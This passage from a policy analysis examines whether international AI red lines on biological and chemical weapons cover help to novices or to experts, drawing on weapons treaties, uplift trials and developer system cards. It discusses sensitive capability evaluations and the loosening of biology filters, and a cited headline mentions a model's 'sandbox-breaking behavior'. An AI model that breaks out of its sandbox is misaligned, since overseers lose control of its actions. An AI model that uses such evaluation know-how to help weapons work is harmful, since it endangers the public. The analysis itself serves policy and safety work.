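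The cyber illustration is a poor guide to the biological tier. In biology, OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a halt to development, mainly concerns help to experts. The organisers' own weapons example prohibits only deployment, which is closer to OpenAI's High level, the one for novices. Following the cyber illustration would therefore put the biological red line at helping experts, even though the required response fits helping novices better.

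The red line names no user, but the organisers' evidence that the danger is current mostly concerns help to novices. To explain why governments should act in 2026, they cite the companies' own assessments of biological misuse, which they describe as ranging from medium for Anthropic to high for OpenAI. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), similarly cited developers' statements that their latest models were approaching dangerous thresholds. Part of the organisers' case therefore rests on a threshold that the companies set for novices.

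In the launch post, however, the organisers objected that nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, and that careful companies lose out as a result. Common rules would answer that objection whether they covered help to novices or help to experts. They would also end the inconsistency of a model crossing one company's limit but not another's, provided that someone first decided which kind of help the rules covered.

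### Explainers and workshops

After the launch, the organisers and their partners described the user differently whenever they described biological help in more detail. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that promotes the Call, requires AI systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* treats the subject more fully. It summarises a closed-door discussion of red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that The Future Society held in London on 4 December 2025. The 76 experts who took part came from 16 countries and included staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes.

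| Element | The Call's questions and answers | OECD.AI article | Red line discussed in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None | Unauthorised user | Malicious actors |
| Activity | Development | Weaponisation | Development, including generating formulas and protein sequences |
| Agent | Any weapon of mass destruction | Any biological weapon | Known or novel CBRN agents |
| Size of increase | Any help | "Detailed, actionable" help | Any information that can assist |
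| What must follow | No deployment | The system refuses, by design | The system does not produce the answer |

The word "unauthorised" in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* separates users by permission instead of skill. A vetted virologist could get an answer that the system refuses to a student and to an equally qualified virologist whom nobody has vetted. This solves a problem with the Beijing sentence, which makes no exception for legitimate researchers. But the rule restricts answers without measuring how much uplift they give. A system would have to refuse detailed instructions that anyone can find in a library, even though they give no uplift. It might allow a brief hint as too general, even though the hint could help an expert more than a full protocol would help a student.

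The article also describes how to make a red line precise enough to test. Policymakers and experts first agree on which behaviour is clearly acceptable and which is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Developers must then prove that their systems do not cross the line, though the article expresses doubt that they can do this for today's language models. For biological help, the method would need separate cases for different users. Explaining how a vaccine works is acceptable for anyone, and coaching a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen is not. Helping a specialist with the same pathogen would fall in the grey area, and whoever chose the cases would have to decide whether to include it.

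The London report gives even the participants' points in the organisers' words, because the discussion was anonymous and The Future Society analysed the transcripts with the help of a software platform. In introducing the topic, the organisers wrote of AI that could significantly uplift "both state and non-state actors" in developing and using CBRN weapons. That includes government programmes, the most expert users. The main risk the participants raised was narrower. They worried that AI would lower the barrier for novices and give malicious people expertise that specialists already have and that used to take years of training.

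The participants' proposed red line no longer mentions novices. It would forbid responses that can assist "malicious actors" in developing CBRN weapons, whether the agents are known or novel. "Malicious actors" describes people by their intentions, so it fits a trained chemist as well as a beginner. In describing the risk, participants had also linked novices with entirely new weapons, the combination that Anterola and colleagues' scheme leaves out. The Future Society warns that the red lines in the report gathered notable support but not full consensus, so the wording should not be taken as the position of all 76 experts.

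A rule that began with worries about novices could restrict legitimate experts the most. One enforcement option in the report is technical guardrails that stop systems from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make a weapon. Biologists who design drugs and vaccines routinely ask for protein sequences, while few novices do. A filter that examines the output cannot determine whether the user is malicious, so it would have to block the biologists too or rely on vetting, as the OECD.AI article implies.

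The report also recommends uplift studies for manipulation but not for weapons, where researchers would have to choose between testing novices and testing experts. On loss of control, it suggests that regulators mainly check whether companies keep their existing commitments. If regulators did the same for weapons, each company would still choose which users its commitments cover.

Further workshops followed in 2026, in Singapore, Delhi and twice in Paris. The 18 February workshop was a side event at the Delhi summit, and AI Safety Connect, which co-hosted the day, described it as building on the Global Call. Segerie (2026) lists officials from the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO among the participants. By July, the organisers were reporting on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website that the same six risks had come up "independently" at every workshop,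 with "CBRN uplift" first.

The organisers overstate slightly when they say "independently", since the London and Delhi sessions both started from the Call and participants could have read its examples beforehand. "CBRN uplift" is also the organisers' label. The London report uses the heading "CBRN threats", and the line under it concerns answers that can assist someone, without comparing that help to what the person could do alone. The organisers describe agreement that AI help with these weapons belongs on the list, but not agreement on whose uplift is unacceptable.

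Other bodies have named a user. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the organisation of national parliaments, introduced an event on extreme AI risks by listing four main concerns, one of which was the facilitation of biological and chemical weapons development "by non-experts". It then presented the Global Call. It attributed the four concerns to independent expert assessments, not to the Call, but a legislator who read the two passages together could easily think that the Call proposes a ban on helping novices.

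### The end-2026 deadline

The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that are operational and have robust enforcement mechanisms. In the questions and answers, the organisers described a less demanding goal for the same date. Either the UN General Assembly could consider a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a joint statement to launch negotiations on a treaty. This goal could be met when talks had barely started and no working rules were in place.

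Neither has happened, as far as is known in early October 2026. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February, but the declaration contained none. CeSIA titled its newsletter about the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The organisers had also hoped that the outcome document of the UN Dialogue in Geneva would define clear and verifiable red lines. Days before the Dialogue opened, Global Partners Digital (2026) was still asking governments to commit to red lines and help define their scope. The Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary on broader themes.

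*AI Red Lines*, the campaign's research agenda from November 2025, includes the question of what the alternatives would be if the international plan failed. Participants in London broadly agreed that harmonising rules step by step, through procurement, sector regulation and model laws, was more realistic than waiting for a universal treaty. Under that approach, a biological threshold might first appear in one country's purchasing rules, and officials there would have to specify which users a supplier must test.

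In September 2025, Transformer judged that the Call was unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition. It cited the Trump administration's complaint that many international efforts had advocated burdensome regulation. A resolution could still pass at the General Assembly this autumn. The last opportunity on The Future Society's list for 2026 is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which the United States is hosting.

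## What the references to the weapons conventions add

The Beijing statement and the Global Call both mention the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions in their sentences on weapons, and the Seoul signatories promised thresholds that align with their home governments' international agreements. Neither convention distinguishes helping novices from helping experts, so the references don't add that distinction to the statements. They do bring in more activities and more agents, and they raise the question of how an AI system could violate a treaty at all.

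### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. It has 15 articles and 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The members hold a review conference about every five years, where they agree on how to interpret the articles.

Under Article I, the main prohibition, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin, in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a vial of anthrax that a state could not lawfully keep for an attack. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints a 2006 declaration in which the members confirmed that the article covers both natural agents and artificially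 created or altered ones, whether they harm people, animals or plants. They also agreed that it applies to developments in any relevant field of science. Article I would cover a pathogen designed by an AI system as clearly as a natural one.

This test takes no account of the maker's skill or the scale of harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover only very large-scale harm. A state that kept a few grams of a crop pathogen for sabotage would breach Article I, but a model that helped someone prepare them would probably cross neither company's threshold. A Seoul signatory that took "align" literally would have to lower its thresholds considerably.

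Article III comes closest to the subject of uplift because it concerns helping others. It forbids states to transfer prohibited items to "any recipient whatsoever", or to assist, encourage or induce in any way "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. Read literally, it forbids giving a student a pathogen but not advising the student, who is neither a state nor an international organisation. AI systems mostly provide advice. The members have since interpreted the article more broadly, declaring in 2006 that it covers any recipient at the international, national or sub-national level, and UNODA summarises it as a duty not to assist "anyone".

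The 2006 declaration also tells states to authorise transfers only when the recipient intends a permitted use. Officials who apply this rule have to check what recipients want an item for, but not how much it would improve their abilities.

Article IV extends the treaty to private people. Each state must take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory and under its jurisdiction or control. In 2006 the members called for criminal laws that apply to companies as well as individuals. If a government knowingly let a company sell a service that coached customers through making a weapon, other states could argue that the government had failed in this duty. The requirement to take "necessary" measures doesn't specify how useful the service must be before the government has to act.

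Article X limits how strict a red line based on the BWC could be. It gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and they agreed not to use the treaty to restrict such exchanges. A rule that stopped AI systems from giving any detailed help with virology would be hard to reconcile with this, whether the person asking was a student or a professor. The 2006 declaration mentions specialists only as people to educate. It urges training for those who know how to modify dangerous agents, so that they understand the risks and their governments' obligations.

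### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for one counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a cylinder of chlorine is lawful if it is meant for treating water, but it is a chemical weapon if someone intends to release it in a crowd.

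The treaty also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. The prohibition covers unlisted chemicals too, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal as soon as someone makes it for an attack.

The CWC is clearer than the BWC about helping others. A state must never assist, encourage or induce, "in any way, anyone" to do anything the treaty forbids its members to do. "Anyone" includes novices, experts and other governments. Each member must also forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything "prohibited to a State Party".

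### Security Council Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the conventions. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They must also pass laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, attempt them or assist in them.

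The Seoul ministers' wording is very similar to the Security Council's. It omits nuclear weapons and, from the list of activities, only possession, transport and transfer. The largest difference is in how much help is prohibited, because the ministers replaced "any form of support" with "meaningfully assist". The Council could prohibit all support because it was addressing governments that decide whom to support, whereas the ministers were writing about software that answers strangers, where some trivial help is unavoidable.

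In a footnote, the Council defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition depends on whether a government authorised the activity, whatever the person's employer or education. The government scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would therefore count as a non-state actor if he posted them. If the ministers borrowed the definition along with the phrase, their sentence covers everyone who acts without a government's authority, without specifying novices or experts.

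| Provision | Who owes the duty | Whose weapons work it concerns | How much help is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article I | Member states | The state's own | Does not concern help |
| BWC, Article III | Member states | Any recipient for transfers; states and international organisations for assistance, widened in 2006 to any recipient | Any |
| BWC, Article IV | Member states | Anyone under the state's jurisdiction or control | Not stated |
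| CWC, ban on assistance | Member states | Anyone | Any |
| CWC, national laws | Member states | People and companies under the state's jurisdiction | Not stated |
| Resolution 1540 | All states | Non-state actors | Any |

All six duties fall on states, and none depends on the skill of the person whom the state helps or must stop. Where the drafters dealt with help directly, they banned all of it. They could do so because they judged help by its purpose, so a government that sells fermenters to a vaccine factory is not assisting a weapons programme. An AI company usually doesn't know its users' purposes, so a ban on any help would stop its model from explaining fermentation.

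### How an AI system could "violate" a treaty

Strictly speaking, an AI system cannot violate either convention, since only states are parties. The members of the BWC sometimes observe this distinction. In the 2006 declaration, they called the use of biological weapons "by the States Parties" effectively a violation, but only condemned use "by anyone". Elsewhere in the declaration, they used the word more loosely when they encouraged professionals to report activities in a state's territory that "could constitute a violation of the Convention" or of criminal law. The red lines probably use the word in this loose sense, but they could still refer to two different situations.

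An AI system might itself do what the treaties forbid. If a person without scientific training asked a system for a toxin, and the system planned the synthesis, booked an automated laboratory online and had it make the toxin, the system would have produced a prohibited item. This is more plausible than it was in 2024. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, describes AI agents that coordinate several stages of design and testing. It warns that such tools, combined with remote laboratories, could in principle let users make complex molecules without handling any ingredients.

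Or the system might help a person do what the treaties forbid. If it advises a trained biologist on growing a pathogen for an attack and the biologist then does the work alone, the system has assisted without producing anything itself.

| Case | The system does what is forbidden | The system helps someone do it |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person has the system make a toxin | Crosses the line | Crosses the line |
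| A trained biologist gets advice and does the work | Does not cross it | Crosses the line |
| A novice gets advice and does the work | Does not cross it | Crosses the line |

Under either interpretation, the prohibition depends on who does the work, regardless of the user's training. The interpretation in which the system acts is difficult to apply to toxins, because whether a toxin is prohibited depends on its purpose, and a system that follows instructions may have no purpose of its own. A court or regulator would have to look at the user's purpose or at what the developer knew.

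The Global Call's example describes systems that facilitate weapons development or "that violate" the conventions. Here "violate" more likely refers to the system's own actions, because if it meant helping someone, it would largely repeat "facilitate". The grammar of the Beijing sentence allows both interpretations, but the helping interpretation adds more because it extends the red line beyond weapon design.

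Neither interpretation clearly covers help with releasing an agent that somebody already has. As NTI notes, Article I and the title of the BWC do not explicitly prohibit use, and the 1996 review conference had to address the omission. To avoid these problems, a drafter could adapt the CWC's phrase and write that no AI system may carry out, or assist anyone in, an activity prohibited to a state party. This would cover both an AI system's own actions and its help to anyone, but it would not specify how much assistance counts.

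### The case for anchoring red lines in the treaties

The Future Society reports that several participants at the Athens Roundtable session in London argued that governments should base red lines on the existing conventions. They feared that new negotiations would produce a weaker treaty. They favoured strategic litigation, in which campaigners or governments bring selected cases so that courts apply the existing prohibitions to AI.

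If a red line referred to the weapons conventions, governments would not need to agree again that biological weapons are unacceptable. The conventions already cover known and novel agents, and they need no amendment when AI improves because they aren't tied to a list of technologies. A threshold like Anthropic's, which requires a novel agent and a well-resourced team, leaves out people whom the conventions cover.

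However, litigation could not easily settle how much help is too much. The participants did not specify which courts they had in mind. Under the BWC itself, a state that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Campaigners could more easily pursue a company under the national criminal laws that Article IV and Resolution 1540 require. Such laws usually punish a helper who knew, or should have known, what the help was for. If a company were convicted of ignoring obvious warnings about one customer, other companies would learn little about how capable a model may be before they must restrict it.

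The participants also thought that competition between the United States and China limits the prospects for new AI treaties and makes existing ones harder to extend, and that the strategic value of these weapons discourages restraint. An episode from 2024 fits this view. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that 63 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed a non-binding text on the need to prevent AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea then took the ideas to the UN General Assembly in a resolution that left out weapons of mass destruction, and 159 states voted for it. The resolution had more support than the Seoul text, though the omission may not be the reason.

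### What the treaty bodies have said about AI

The OPCW report is the most detailed work on AI by the advisers to either convention. At the Director-General's request, a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 member states studied the subject during 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. The group concluded that AI could reduce both the expertise and the time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. Needing less expertise matters most to novices, while specialists benefit more from saving time. The group did not rank the two dangers or propose a threshold for either.

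Its best-known example is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The experts treated the study as evidence that such models reduce the expertise needed to find dangerous molecules. But the researchers were drug-discovery specialists, and making a molecule is much harder than predicting one. The study is better evidence of how a model can help people who already know how to use it.

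The Global Call's organisers suggested that the OPCW's work on misuse could form the basis of red lines. But the experts recommended a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual queries on chemistry platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new ingredients without a clear commercial reason. These signs describe suspicious behaviour by users, whereas a red line would have to describe an unacceptable AI system. The OPCW still has to draw up the full list, possibly through workshops with member states.

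The experts also wanted the OPCW to keep a record of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and to pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. They discussed checks on users' identity and purpose, filters against prohibited designs, and tests before release. Checks on purpose fit the conventions better than a rule about skill would, because the conventions allow the same work for protection that they prohibit for attack.

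One recommendation would conflict with a strict ban on helping experts. The group wants the OPCW's staff to consider using AI to map the chemicals related to known weapons, and to look for new ways of making such weapons from uncontrolled ingredients. The OPCW exists to prevent chemical weapons, but this would still be AI helping experts with new methods. A red line would have to exempt protective work to allow this, as the general purpose criterion already does.

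Work on AI under the BWC is less advanced. In February 2024, less than two weeks before the Beijing meeting, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, hosted a trial in Trieste of a scientific advisory body for the treaty. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, focused on AI and stressed that its implications for biology need continuous review.

A working group of member states has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, printed in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its conclusions by consensus, so a single state can block them. Member states would then consider the conclusions at the tenth review conference, due no later than 2027, or at an earlier special conference if they call one. Without a special conference, they are unlikely to agree on a rule about AI assistance by the Global Call's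 deadline.

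## Which readings current models would already breach

None of the international texts came with a test for whether a model has breached it. The best substitutes are a few trials with human participants and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. These support a rough judgment about the models of 2025 and 2026, which depends on whether a text covers help to novices or help to experts. "Breach" is a loose word here, because none of the texts is legally binding.

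### What developers have declared about novices

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) appeared on 17 July 2025 with the launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can research a subject, browse the web and run code for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk, the company's level for help to novices with known biological agents. At the launch, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5's reasoning model a few weeks later.

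Fortune reported that the rating meant the agent could meaningfully help novices, which is more than OpenAI had claimed. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for acting before it had definitive evidence. Acting on incomplete evidence is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but OpenAI would give the same rating to a model it knew to be dangerous and to one whose danger it could not rule out. The rating is therefore poor evidence that a model has crossed a red line.

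Anthropic takes a similar approach to CB-1, its threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses CB-1. It treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule this out for earlier, weaker models and has seen no compelling evidence to the contrary.

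The automated tests behind this decision did not involve novices, so they measured what the model knows but not what novices could do with it. On virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On two long planning tasks in virology it scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. In a test of whether it could get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks, it scored below the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

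MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the company treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in this group in July. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise. Sonnet 5 would therefore probably not breach a red line against substantial help to novices, but whether it would breach one against substantial help to experts is unknown.

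### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI help to novices in a physical laboratory, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instructors on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, so they should have helped at least as much as the public versions would have.

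| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Chance could easily explain the first difference. The second falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the third meets it. But the third leaves out participants who dropped out, possibly for reasons related to how well they were doing.

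Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

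In the first section's invented example, AI made the novice ten times as likely to succeed. The trial's results make it very unlikely that mid-2025 models give a gain that large on a typical laboratory task. But small gains can multiply, because an attacker has to complete every stage. If AI improved the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The trial showed no sign of this, as the modelled gain for the sequence of three core tasks was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

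The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. A red line against "substantial" help to novices might well cover a doubling, which this trial would probably have missed.

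The trial's design affects how far its result applies to a real weapons project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI would help a novice obtain them. They also gave everyone only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that heavier use alone would not have changed the result, though more skilful use might have.

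Participants in the trial had Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 from the start, but got GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Evidence about newer models

No comparable trial with models released in 2026 appears to have come out since. METR (2026) reports that the earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It considers the money less of an obstacle than people might assume, since leading biology benchmarks have cost similar amounts. The time is harder to avoid, as participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and by June Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

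A reanalysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives some indication of what better models might change. It examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them by hand.

| Stage of the task | Participants in the AI group |
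|---|---|
| Started out in the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original researchers counted 56 participants as choosing correctly because those participants had asked for the right pieces, often along with several others. Of these, 12 (21%) succeeded at the bench, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

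If all 60 participants who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one task. The same people would still have had to produce a virus, the only task where the AI group did slightly worse on an intermediate milestone.

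Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience protects the public much. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But if novices can already do more than experts assumed, AI has less to add, so this argument does not by itself show that AI makes novices more dangerous.

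The gains look much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only internet search, on tasks that need no laboratory. Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The critique *Novice Uplift?* puts the headline gain in accuracy at 4.16-fold, but notes that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. That 12-point rise is still larger than anything the laboratory trial detected on its main measure. Whether it breaches a rule on novices depends on which activity the rule covers. The Beijing scientists wrote "design", much of which happens on a computer, so these results are more relevant to their sentence than a trial of laboratory technique.

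### Experts and Mythos 5

Anthropic's firmest statement about uplift from its 2026 models concerns experts. In the June card, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expects the model can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because the model cannot replace most kinds of world-class specialist. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 close to the threshold.

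Three exercises with human participants contributed to the decision:

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease | Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, for 16 hours | Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist |
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced AI user | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
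| Planning with a novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet, working alone | Moderate uplift overall, and a significant gain over the internet group |

Anthropic regards the crop exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capabilities, because the model seemed to erase the specialists' advantage. But the exercise had only six teams, and if luck alone had decided the ranking, general biologists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure what the same people could have done without it. Graders estimated that the teams' output would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If they were right, the teams worked dozens of times faster than usual.

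Anthropic describes the participants in the chemical exercise and the biological scenario as non-experts, presumably meaning that they were not weapons specialists, although each chemist and one member of each biological team had a doctorate. Under Microsoft's thresholds, a person with a doctorate is an expert. The same result could therefore count as evidence of novice uplift under Anthropic's usage and of expert uplift under Microsoft's. An international text that used "novice" or "expert" without a definition would be open to the same conflicting readings.

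In the chemical results, Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to users who had more expertise and were better at getting answers from it. Hong and colleagues suggested a reason when they tried to explain why their novices gained so little. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may not know that the answer is wrong. If this pattern holds, texts that mention only novices leave out the users whom current models help most.

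The case against CB-2 rests mainly on the model's weaknesses. It reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It also tended to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test any of the model's designs in a laboratory before launch, so it has no experimental evidence for its worries or its reassurances.

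The verdict depends partly on the definition that Anthropic adopted in May, a month before the card. *CB Threat Models* gives the earlier wording, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced actors comes close to meeting the old requirement on assistance, and fits it much better than the new one. But it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because the finding does not settle whether the model could help cause damage on that scale, which is greater than the current definition requires.

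In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again placed the model short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. MCNAIR notes that, to its knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from a card Anthropic published on 28 May. Anthropic also used people to test Mythos 5.1. But if its automated tests were already near their limits in the spring, running them again would provide little evidence of how much the model had changed.

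### Verdicts on the four texts

The table treats each text as if it covered only novices, then only experts. The Seoul Commitments require companies to keep to their own thresholds, so the verdicts in that row depend on which thresholds the companies have declared.

| Text | If it covers help to novices | If it covers help to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | **Impossible to tell.** The only large laboratory trial used 2025 models and did not test weapon design, and "substantially" has no measure. | **Breached**, if Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced actors working on novel weapons. |
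| Seoul Commitments | **Not breached**, by the companies' account. OpenAI and Anthropic act as if their models had reached the novice thresholds, and have added safeguards. | **Not breached**, by Anthropic's account. It judges Mythos 5 and 5.1 to be short of its threshold for novel weapons. |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | **Impossible to tell.** Novices with AI tended to get further in the trial, but the ministers did not define "meaningfully". | **Breached**, if Anthropic is right, in the sense that a model has the capability the ministers described. They prohibited nothing. |
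| Global Call's example | **Breached** if any help counts. **Impossible to tell** if a regulator adds a minimum. | **Breached**, if Anthropic is right. Approved researchers can use Mythos models without the strictest biology filters, and the example concerns what a system can do. |

Whether current models already breach the Beijing statement or the ministers' sentence depends on whether each text is read as referring to novices or experts. Someone who thinks the Beijing scientists meant novices can reasonably say that no one knows whether any model has crossed their line, while someone who thinks they meant experts can say that a model had crossed it by June 2026. Both can accept every result in the system cards and the trial.

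The verdicts are clearer in the expert column, even though developers added most of their early safeguards out of concern for novices, because the companies made different kinds of statements about the two groups. OpenAI and Anthropic said they could not rule out a danger in the case of novices, whereas Anthropic said it believes the danger exists in the case of experts, though it denies that this danger reaches its threshold.

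The expert verdicts are still fragile because they depend on one company, Anthropic, assessing its own model through planning exercises and reviewers' opinions. A regulator that insisted on laboratory evidence would have to replace "breached" with "impossible to tell" in the Beijing and ministerial rows. Anthropic also has reasons to describe its models as powerful, though a company that wanted to avoid restrictions would be unlikely to volunteer that its product could help people develop weapons.

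The two "not breached" verdicts for the Seoul Commitments are the least informative, because the companies judge themselves. If Anthropic had kept its April wording, it might have had to reach a different verdict on the same model. Even then, the Commitments would have allowed it to release the model if it judged the safeguards sufficient.

### Capability, effect and deployment

Whether a model breaches a red line also depends on whether the text covers the model's capabilities or the version the public can use. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so a text about capability would treat them alike. On an expert reading, the ministers' sentence would cover both, because the ministers wanted to assess a model's capabilities before taking its safeguards into account. A rule about the public version would treat them differently, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology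 queries blocked. In Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers the blocked questions instead.

This substitution provides most of the protection against misuse by experts, because Anthropic has not placed any Opus model at CB-2. It provides less against novices, because Anthropic treats recent Opus models as having CB-1 capabilities too. Protection there comes from the filters Anthropic applies to those models to prevent misuse of known agents. Hong and colleagues switched such filters off, and no published trial shows how much the filters reduce a determined novice's gain.

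A verdict about deployment can also change without any change in the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before, and blocking fewer harmless questions need not help anyone make a weapon. But an inspector who approved Fable 5 in June would have had to check it again in August.

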